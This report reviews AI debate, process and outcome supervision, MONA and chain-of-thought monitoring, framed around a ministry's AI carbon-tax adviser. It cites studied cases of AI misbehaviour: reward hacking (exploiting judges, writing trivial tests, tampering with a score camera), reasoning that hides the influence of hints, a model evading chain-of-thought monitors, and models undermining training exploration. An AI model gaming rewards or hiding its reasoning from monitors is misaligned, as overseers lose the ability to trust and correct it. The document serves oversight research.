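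*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. It uses a method called cross-examination, in which Alice writes out her whole calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge looks only at that step. If the calculation consists of *s* simple logical steps, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to read which step Bob chose, one for the result Alice gave there, and two for that step's inputs.

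Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this holds generally. For any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. When the answer depends on every part of the input, no debate can work if the judge reads far fewer bits.

These figures count only what the judge reads, and again assume all-powerful debaters. Alice still has to write out the whole calculation in steps that the judge can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because an AI's own reasoning can be short even when the version in human-sized steps is too long for any AI to write. The debaters would then have to explore one path through an argument that nobody has written out in full.

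### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a project that tested the 2018 proposal with people as both debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits this into two claims, that no number in the lower half of the range of possible divisors divides it and that no number in the upper half does. A standard test quickly shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and an ordinary computer may have no practical way to find them. So Bob knows that one of Alice's two claims is false, but can't tell which. If he had to guess at each of the tree's 20 levels, he would reach a single false claim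 at the bottom in about one in a million debates.

In this example, Bob could show the judge the test, but arguments about policy may have no such test. Alice might defend a very high carbon tax with 10,000 estimates of damage, one for each crop in each region. Bob could have good reason to think the total is far too high without being able to say which estimates are wrong. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there is a hidden error, because Bob would then say so every time, and long arguments would lose even when they were correct.

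One way to avoid the problem is to make Alice write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras took this approach in 2024, and it means an honest debater can win without unlimited computing power. But this approach gives up the main advantage of following a single path, which is that nobody has to write out the rest of the argument.

### Making Alice find the error

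Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, puts the burden of finding the error on Alice. She still splits her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and they continue the debate on that part. If nobody can locate the flaw in Alice's argument, she can't show that Bob's doubts are misplaced either, so Bob wins.

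Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 parts and fails if any part is false. Exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. Bob can give each part a 99.9% chance of being true, and Alice can't point to one where he is clearly wrong. But if the parts were independent, there would be only about a 37% chance that all 1,000 were true, so the judge shouldn't accept the argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves two guarantees for this method. An honest Alice can always win if she can split the question into parts she can solve and the split is stable, meaning that small changes in the parts' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated, and he doesn't need much more computing power than she does.

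So if an argument is unstable, the method errs on the side of rejecting it. Some true arguments will be rejected because every practical way of splitting them is delicate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgments. An earlier version of the proof defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed it.

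Those three and Brown-Cohen have since simplified the method. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her claims to debate further.

In one example, an AI has done some social science research, and everyone agrees that one of its assumptions is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice claims that two thirds of the papers meet that condition. If the assumption is in fact unjustified, at most half of them do, so she has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, he has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a wrongly counted one. If Alice had instead claimed that 50 of 99 papers met the condition, one wrongly counted paper would be enough to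 remove her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can object that her claim is too sensitive, and he wins.

Debate saves more work as the argument gets deeper. If an argument has five levels and each claim splits into 99 parts, there are about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Alice claims at every level that two thirds of the parts hold, Bob has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a false answer in any one debate. If they repeat the debate 5,000 times, he has a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once.

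In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. The earlier method guaranteed honest answers only on most questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses no information about human judgments beyond the verdicts themselves. To improve on it, researchers would have to learn something about how people judge, such as the kinds of claim they tend to get wrong.

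### When the AI's advantage is knowledge

The theory so far assumes that AI systems outdo people mainly in computing power. Lechner and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a superhuman AI probably couldn't solve the hardest cases of the problems in these theorems, because it's likely that no physical machine could. When an AI seems to manage it, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. This seems right for much of what a carbon tax adviser would offer, since its advantage over the ministry would come largely from having read about carbon prices in dozens of other countries.

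Lechner and colleagues therefore study how debaters learn. Their debaters face a series of questions without knowing the judge's standards in advance. They propose an answer to each question, argue about it, and learn only whether the judge thought the debate proved the answer, never whether the answer was right.

In some problems of this kind, debaters can learn the right answers only if they cooperate instead of trying to beat each other. Cooperative debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They still raise objections, but only those that help the judge reach the right verdict. So competition, which the original proposal relies on to expose errors, may sometimes prevent debaters from learning the truth.

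A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also lead the debaters to make many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the debaters would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts raise that number to at least proportional to *d* times *k*. With *d* = 10 and 20 wrong verdicts, that is on the scale of 200 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as the number of wrong labels. Ordinary debates may go much better than these worst cases, but the results show that debaters can make many mistakes even when the judge is nearly always right.

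### Whether debate helps people

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. They normally assign that answer at random, so the AI argues for the wrong one half the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of at most 100 words.

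*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a more contentious subject, 121 factual claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Over three rounds, they questioned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which acted either as two opposing debaters or as one consultant. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments in both studies.

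| Study | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate helped in both studies, but the judges still made many mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The study's 507 judgments also cover five conditions, so the main result comes from a fraction of them. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve.

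Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped people with mainstream views most, who were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Among the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. The study therefore gives a ministry only weak support for hoping that debate would most help officials whose views are wrong. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

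Consultancy did badly partly because the consultant's side was assigned at random. When the consultant in the COVID-19 study argued for a false answer against people who had started out right, only 49.3% stayed right. But when it argued for the truth against people who had started out wrong, 74.7% changed their minds. Across all sessions, judges ended up right about 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and about 37% with an untruthful one. At those rates, a single adviser would match debate's 70.1% if it argued for the truth about 70% of the time. A ministry whose adviser is more reliable than that might do better to rely on the adviser alone. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, which is usually the case with questions that people can't check.

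Groups of judges did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after the debates and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A panel's confidence might help an official decide whether to rely on its verdict. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone.

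Earlier experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues describe studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debate beat consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer without one. Debate may therefore help a ministry whose officials have no time to read thousands of pages, since debaters could find the relevant passages for them. The findings are less encouraging for cases where officials have read everything and still can't tell who is right.

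### Whether debate helps weaker AI judges

People are too slow to judge as many debates as training requires, so developers would mostly use AI judges. Carro and colleagues had less success with AI judges. Before they gave the models any false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could easily do more harm than good.

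Panels of identical AI judges didn't solve the problem. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, a copy in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models from different companies, judges in the minority adopted correct answers more often than they gave them up, and discussion significantly improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven.

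*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. One model answers a programming or logic problem, a critic can agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. Neither the first model nor the critic has to defend an answer it would reject, so the comparison with a single adviser is fairer than in the studies with people.

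Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy for three of five pairs of models. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and it came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference for the other two pairs.

The successful pairs were the ones in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those it reached with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Because they studied only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis.

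In the same study, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a judge who wants only a verdict on one answer can skip the rebuttals.

### Training models to debate

These experiments used finished models, but debate was originally meant for training models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that use at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge provides the reward. Its main weakness is reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

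Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, which the model wrote in the role of Alice. In another, the judge also saw a critique, which the same model wrote in the role of Bob. Bob earned more reward when Alice earned less. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

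Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a clear sign of reward hacking. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without Bob, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model rewarded directly for matching the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that model and Alice without Bob.

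Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two extra points, because nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked on a question without known answers. A developer training a carbon tax adviser on an AI judge's approval would see the reward going up but could not tell that the advice had started to get worse.

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict them. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

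A word limit works because the judge's bias toward longer arguments was easy to spot. Debaters might also find biases that nobody has noticed, and human judges have many biases too. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If officials tend to trust figures from their own ministry, for example, a debater trained on their verdicts will learn to cite those figures whether or not they are right.

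A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to show that none of this undermines it. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) based on debate. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, debate training helps make a system honest if debate supplies a trustworthy reward. The safety case also relies on assumptions about obfuscated arguments, whether training settles on good strategies, and whether the models explore enough possible arguments during training.

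A model could deliberately undermine that exploration by avoiding arguments that would lead training to change it. *Can we trust the judge* describes a precaution from Buhl and colleagues, who suggest holding Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws that a human judge might miss. Current evidence supports only parts of the safety case. Kenton and colleagues showed that the reward can stay fairly reliable in mathematics. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments in theory, but it also rejects unstable ones.

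### What carries over to a carbon tax

Debate should help most with the parts of a carbon tax recommendation where an official can settle the dispute by looking something up. For example, an official could confirm from two lines of the budget that the ministry spent the same $1.5 billion twice.

Forecasts are harder to judge. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether steel makers would move abroad, they can narrow the dispute to how companies responded to earlier taxes. The official can check whether they quote the evidence correctly, but she can't look up whether companies will respond the same way next time, so the debaters are then competing to sound plausible. Developers could test the debaters on old forecasts whose outcomes are now known, although there have been few carbon taxes and each country's circumstances were different.

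Disagreements about values fit the theory poorly. The theorems assume that human judgment gives fixed, correct answers to small questions. The moral question in choosing a discount rate has no such answer, so debaters arguing about it would only learn to predict the verdict of whichever official was judging.

They might also favour one side for reasons unrelated to the arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the 507-judgment study, found the effect in its title using subjective questions. The only judge was an AI, and its accuracy couldn't be measured because the questions had no right answers. If officials respond in the same way, a debate between two copies of a model that favours a 2% discount rate would give 2% an unfair advantage. Using models from different developers might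 reduce this, unless the models share the same leanings.

The idea of stability could still help here. A claim that a ton of carbon does at least $100 of harm fits all three of the EPA's estimates ($120, $190 and $340), so Alice could defend it without settling the discount rate. A claim that the harm is between $180 and $200 fits only one estimate, and Bob should be able to defeat it by pointing that out. The ministry would then know that the narrower claim depends on which discount rate it chooses.

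We also don't know whether the experimental results apply to policy. Kenton and colleagues could detect reward hacking because mathematics problems have known answers. Elasky and colleagues say it is still a hypothesis that debate helps in fields without such answers. Until someone tests this, a ministry has little reason to let an AI judge's verdict decide a policy, or to assume that an adviser trained through debate is honest about policy.

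A ministry could use debate more modestly today by asking an AI from a different developer to criticise each recommendation once, and having an official check the objections. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks what the critic says. The ministry could test this by planting known mistakes in old tax memos and recording which ones the critic finds, which ones officials find on their own, and how often officials accept an objection without checking the figures.

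## Rewarding and reading the reasoning instead of the result

Debate helps officials judge a recommendation that an AI has already made. Developers can also act earlier, by choosing what to reward while they train the adviser. Under outcome supervision, they reward the model for its final answer or its result. Under process supervision, they reward it for steps that a supervisor judges sound. For a model that works through a question in several steps, the rewards are:

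Outcome supervision: reward = G(final answer)

Process supervision: reward for step *k* = J(step *k*, given the question and the earlier steps)

G is a grade, often from a program that compares the answer with an answer key. J is a judgment by a person, or by a second model that has learned to predict people's judgments. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) distinguishes process supervision, which reveals the value of each step, from outcome supervision, which reveals only the total. If a ten-step memo on carbon taxation earns 9 points out of 10, the total doesn't show which step was bad.

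Outcome supervision can also reward bad reasoning, because a grader that checks only the answer gives full marks to any solution that ends correctly. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. A model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its working included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

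### When the result arrives in 20 years

If a country adopts a carbon tax in 2027, nobody can measure its effects in 2047 until that year. A supervisor who wants to train an adviser before then has to judge either the adviser's reasoning or a forecast of the result. A forecast gives a convenient single number, but an adviser trained on it will learn the forecast's omissions, as it would with any simulator.

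One main reason Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives for supervising process is that, for policy and for forecasts that cover decades, gathering data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". If developers rely on outcomes, AI will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations. Ought also points out that people already trust some things without having seen similar ones succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its parts and plan were well understood. Economists understand households and steel makers much less well than that, so sound reasoning is a weaker guarantee that a carbon tax will work, but a ministry has little else to judge the tax by.

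A system can also combine the two kinds of supervision. Ought describes a business adviser that learns to make decisions a supervisor approves in advance, and uses an opaque predictor of long-term results only to choose between options the supervisor finds about equally good. A ministry could do the same with three rebate designs its economists have already approved. If the predictor is wrong, the ministry still gets a design its economists can defend.

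### Tests on mathematics

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first thorough comparison in 2022, using mathematics problems for schoolchildren. Their outcome-supervised model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, while their process-supervised model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In some tests, a reward model (a second model that scores solutions) helped choose the best of 96 attempts.

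| Training | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with flawed working (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Process | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Outcome, with a reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Process, with a reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |

The type of supervision made little difference to how often the models got the right answer, but a larger difference to how often they got it through flawed working. The figures for flawed working are noisy. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if both people checking a solution had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one was enough.

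The reward model in these tests was trained only on final-answer labels, but its scores agreed with those labels 77% of the time and with people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time. Recognising a sound step was apparently easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the score, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. They recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process supervision elsewhere, which clearly includes advice on a carbon tax.

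*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, so one weak step was enough to give a solution a low score. Four steps at 95% give a score of 0.81, while three near-certain steps and one at 60% give less than 0.6.

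Choosing among many attempts in this way solved 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used the same data for both. Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an alignment tax, and Lightman and colleagues concluded that here the tax was negative. They tested the reward models only on choosing between finished solutions and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

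In both experiments, the people who judged the steps had help that a ministry's economists wouldn't have. Uesato and colleagues showed them a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues showed them the right final answer. Someone who knows that the answer is 14 can tell that a solution ending in 12 contains a mistake before finding it. An economist reading a memo that ends in $60 a ton has no known answer to compare that figure with.

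### Why developers went back to rewarding answers

Despite these results, the best-known recipe for training reasoning models rewards answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning its early attempt at process supervision. Individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and intermediate steps are hard to check. Using a model as the judge led to reward hacking, and the judge needed regular retraining. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored answers or steps.

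*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that rewarding each step might have prevented DeepSeek's model from learning to go back and correct itself, which it learned to do when rewarded only for its answers. According to the guide, rewarding steps was unnecessary mainly because mathematics and programming have checkable answers, and rewarding only answers may not be enough for subjective tasks. The success of answer-only rewards in those fields is therefore weak evidence that they would suit policy.

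DeepSeek's objections to process supervision also apply to policy. A model that judges steps can learn to give high scores to memos that sound rigorous, and an adviser can learn to write them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes another problem with AI agents that act in the world. It often isn't clear whether a single action was right, so developers estimate its value from what eventually happened. For a carbon tax, that would again mean waiting 20 years for the outcome.

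Ought expected commercial pressure to push in the same direction. A developer can nearly always improve a system's score on any one measure by training the whole system on it, but its parts then stop having separate jobs that people can understand.

### Approving steps in advance

Rewarding steps doesn't by itself stop a model from learning long plans that nobody understands. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training also gives each step credit for the rewards that follow it:

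Credit for step *k* = *r*ₖ + γ*r*ₖ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₖ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward for a single step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. A step that earns little can still get a lot of credit if it makes later rewards easier to obtain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it gives each step this credit instead:

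Credit for step *k* = *r*ₖ + *a*ₖ

The approval *a*ₖ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step led to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

Suppose an adviser first proposes the indicators by which the ministry will judge a carbon tax, and then designs the tax. Officials score the list of indicators, and a program scores the design against those indicators. A thorough list gets 6 points, and the best design under it gets another 6. A narrow list that omits factories moving abroad gets only 5, but makes it easy to produce a design that gets 9. With γ = 1, ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors the narrow list by 14 points to 12. MONA uses only the officials' scores for the lists, which include their approval, so it favors the thorough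 list by 6 to 5.

One experiment in the MONA paper has much the same structure. A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned a reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, and its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although both versions received the same feedback.

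In a second experiment, ordinary training produced a model whose loan decisions depended on applicants' nationality, despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality. In a third experiment, a simple grid game, agents that planned further ahead learned to tamper with the camera that recorded their score, but the MONA agent didn't.

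The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model continue from each step and based approval on the outcome, the loan model went back to using nationality. They suggest approval could come from human ratings, prediction markets or whole research projects. A ministry should probably be more careful with a simulator that runs the adviser's plan and scores the outcome, since the adviser could learn to exploit it in a similar way.

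MONA limits capability by design. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. No overseer would have approved it in advance, so Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA system would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. It would probably also miss the carbon tax schedule that jumps in the eighth year. A MONA system could still outperform people, and it has more room to do so than a system that imitates them, because an overseer can approve a good step that she would never have thought of.

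The method also doesn't stop a model from earning approval dishonestly in a single step, for example by telling officials what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest that the overseer can accurately judge. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

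### Reading what a model writes as it works

A supervisor can also read a model's reasoning without rewarding it. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations give two reasons why this text can reveal misbehaviour.

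The first reason is that models sometimes need to write their reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each word by passing information through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many consecutive steps of reasoning a model can do in a single pass. To do more, it has to write something down and read it back, so on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning must appear in the text. The second reason is that models often reason in writing out of habit, even when they don't need to. For example, some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

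Outcome supervision has an unexpected advantage. Because it rewards only the answer, it doesn't directly push a model to make its chain of thought look respectable, so the chain of thought may contain things that a polished memo would leave out. Process supervision can remove this advantage, because a model rewarded for steps that look sound may learn to write them regardless of what actually determines its answer. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision might still be worthwhile, since it could lead models to reason more safely and let people supervise tasks whose results they can't evaluate.

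A developer could try to get both benefits by rewarding only the memo that officials read, not the chain of thought. DeepSeek did this in part. It scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but it also checked the reasoning for harmful content. However, the same network produces both texts, so training one can change the other. Korbak and colleagues also warn that showing chains of thought to users could backfire, because developers would then want them to look good. A government that published its adviser's full reasoning for transparency might create the same pressure.

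### Testing whether the written reasoning is faithful

A faithful explanation truthfully reports how the model reached its answer. The usual test adds a hint to a question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint but its chain of thought never mentions the hint, the explanation is unfaithful. If the model is advising on a carbon tax, the hint could be a neighbouring country's rate.

Researchers at Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 on reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), as few as 25% of these models' explanations were faithful for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher figures for reasoning models, but they depend heavily on the method used to classify the explanations. One automatic method rated 69.7% of them faithful, and another rated 82.6%. For hints that played on a model's tendency to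 agree with users, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Relative rankings were more consistent than the percentages.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also compared the chain of thought with the answer that users see. Models sometimes mentioned the hint in the chain of thought but not in the answer, and almost never did the reverse. An official who reads only the finished memo is therefore likely to miss influences that the chain of thought would have shown.

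Even a model's written reasoning may come too late to explain its answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would use a hint. Their predictions, made before the model had written any reasoning, were as good as those of an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought.

Reasoning can also look responsible while departing from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stick to a source document. In 65.1% of its reasoning on one set of sources, a version of Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then misrepresented it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. A ministry could run into either problem when it asks for a neutral summary of an industry's objections to a carbon tax.

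Hint tests may exaggerate how unfaithful written reasoning is on harder tasks. A model can use a hint without any reasoning, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. When recommending a carbon tax, a model probably has to write out the many steps of estimating household bills, but it doesn't have to write out a preference for the neighbour's rate.

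### Monitorability and its decline

Nobody can fully establish what caused an answer, so many researchers now measure monitorability instead, meaning how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what matters. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses three kinds of test, which check whether a monitor can spot an outside influence, whether the text reveals the steps that the task requires, and whether the monitor can use the text to predict some property of the final response. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measures that take fewer resources, including legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the text.

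*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) uses a score that allows for answers the model would have got right anyway. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time without a hint and 80% with one. At least (80 − 40) / 80, or half, of its right answers with the hint must be due to the hint. If a monitor finds signs of the hint in only 30% of those right answers, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A score of 1, the maximum, means the monitor flagged at least as many answers as the hint must have produced.

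Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability could decline if developers greatly expanded outcome-based training, rewarded the reasoning text directly, or adopted designs that let models reason internally. They asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to, though OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited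 to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, a less monitorable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

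It isn't clear why monitorability fell. Stronger models may need to write less down. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses a looped design, which sends information through the same layers several times before producing each word. This allows more reasoning between words, so less of it has to appear in the text. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on small open models. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight and told the smaller model to hide the cue it had been given, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering problems but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

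So the looped design may not explain Astra's result. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) predicts that models will be harder to monitor if they do a lot of reasoning outside the text, partly because they may learn to think in less human ways, such as following several lines of thought at once.

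### What legible reasoning costs, and what it is worth

Keeping reasoning legible can lower or raise a model's performance, depending on how developers do it. DeepSeek's model performed slightly worse when it was rewarded for keeping to one language. Process supervision improved performance in Lightman's mathematics tests. MONA rules out strategies that no overseer would approve, and developers who avoid designs such as looping lose whatever extra capability those designs bring. Nobody has measured these effects for policy advice. The losses are probably small for a household rebate and could be large for the schedule that jumps in the eighth year.

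Unreadable reasoning hinders oversight more in policy than in mathematics, where a person can check a model's final answer without knowing how the model found it. A ministry can't check a proposed carbon tax that way, so if it couldn't read the AI adviser's reasoning, it would have to trust the adviser's record on other tasks. This seems a good reason to accept a less capable policy adviser in exchange for readable reasoning, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse.

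But legible reasoning is much less useful if it isn't faithful, and most people in the survey by Keswani and colleagues said they wanted truthful explanations. An official can still check whether a memo's argument is sound without knowing whether that argument produced the recommendation. However, sound arguments can lead to several different tax rates, and something the adviser never mentions may determine which one it recommends.

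A ministry could look for such influences with its own version of the hint test, asking the adviser for a recommendation 100 times without mentioning other countries and another 100 times with a neighbour's rate of $45 in the briefing papers. If the recommendations move towards $45 and the reasoning rarely mentions the neighbour, officials will know that the memos leave out something important. If the recommendations don't move, the ministry has ruled out only that one influence.

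## Whose values the advice follows

An adviser can report its reasoning truthfully and still settle a moral question where few officials will look. In a memo on carbon taxation, this is often the discount rate, which can fit on one line of an appendix. Climate damage of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $226 today at a rate of 1.5%, but only about $7.60 at 5%. An adviser that picks a rate without comment has therefore decided much of what the ministry asked.

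### The moral part of a discount rate

Economists often build the rate from separate parts, using a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The last term, δ, is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less just because they live later. Evidence can improve a forecast of growth, but δ is a moral judgment, and η is partly one.

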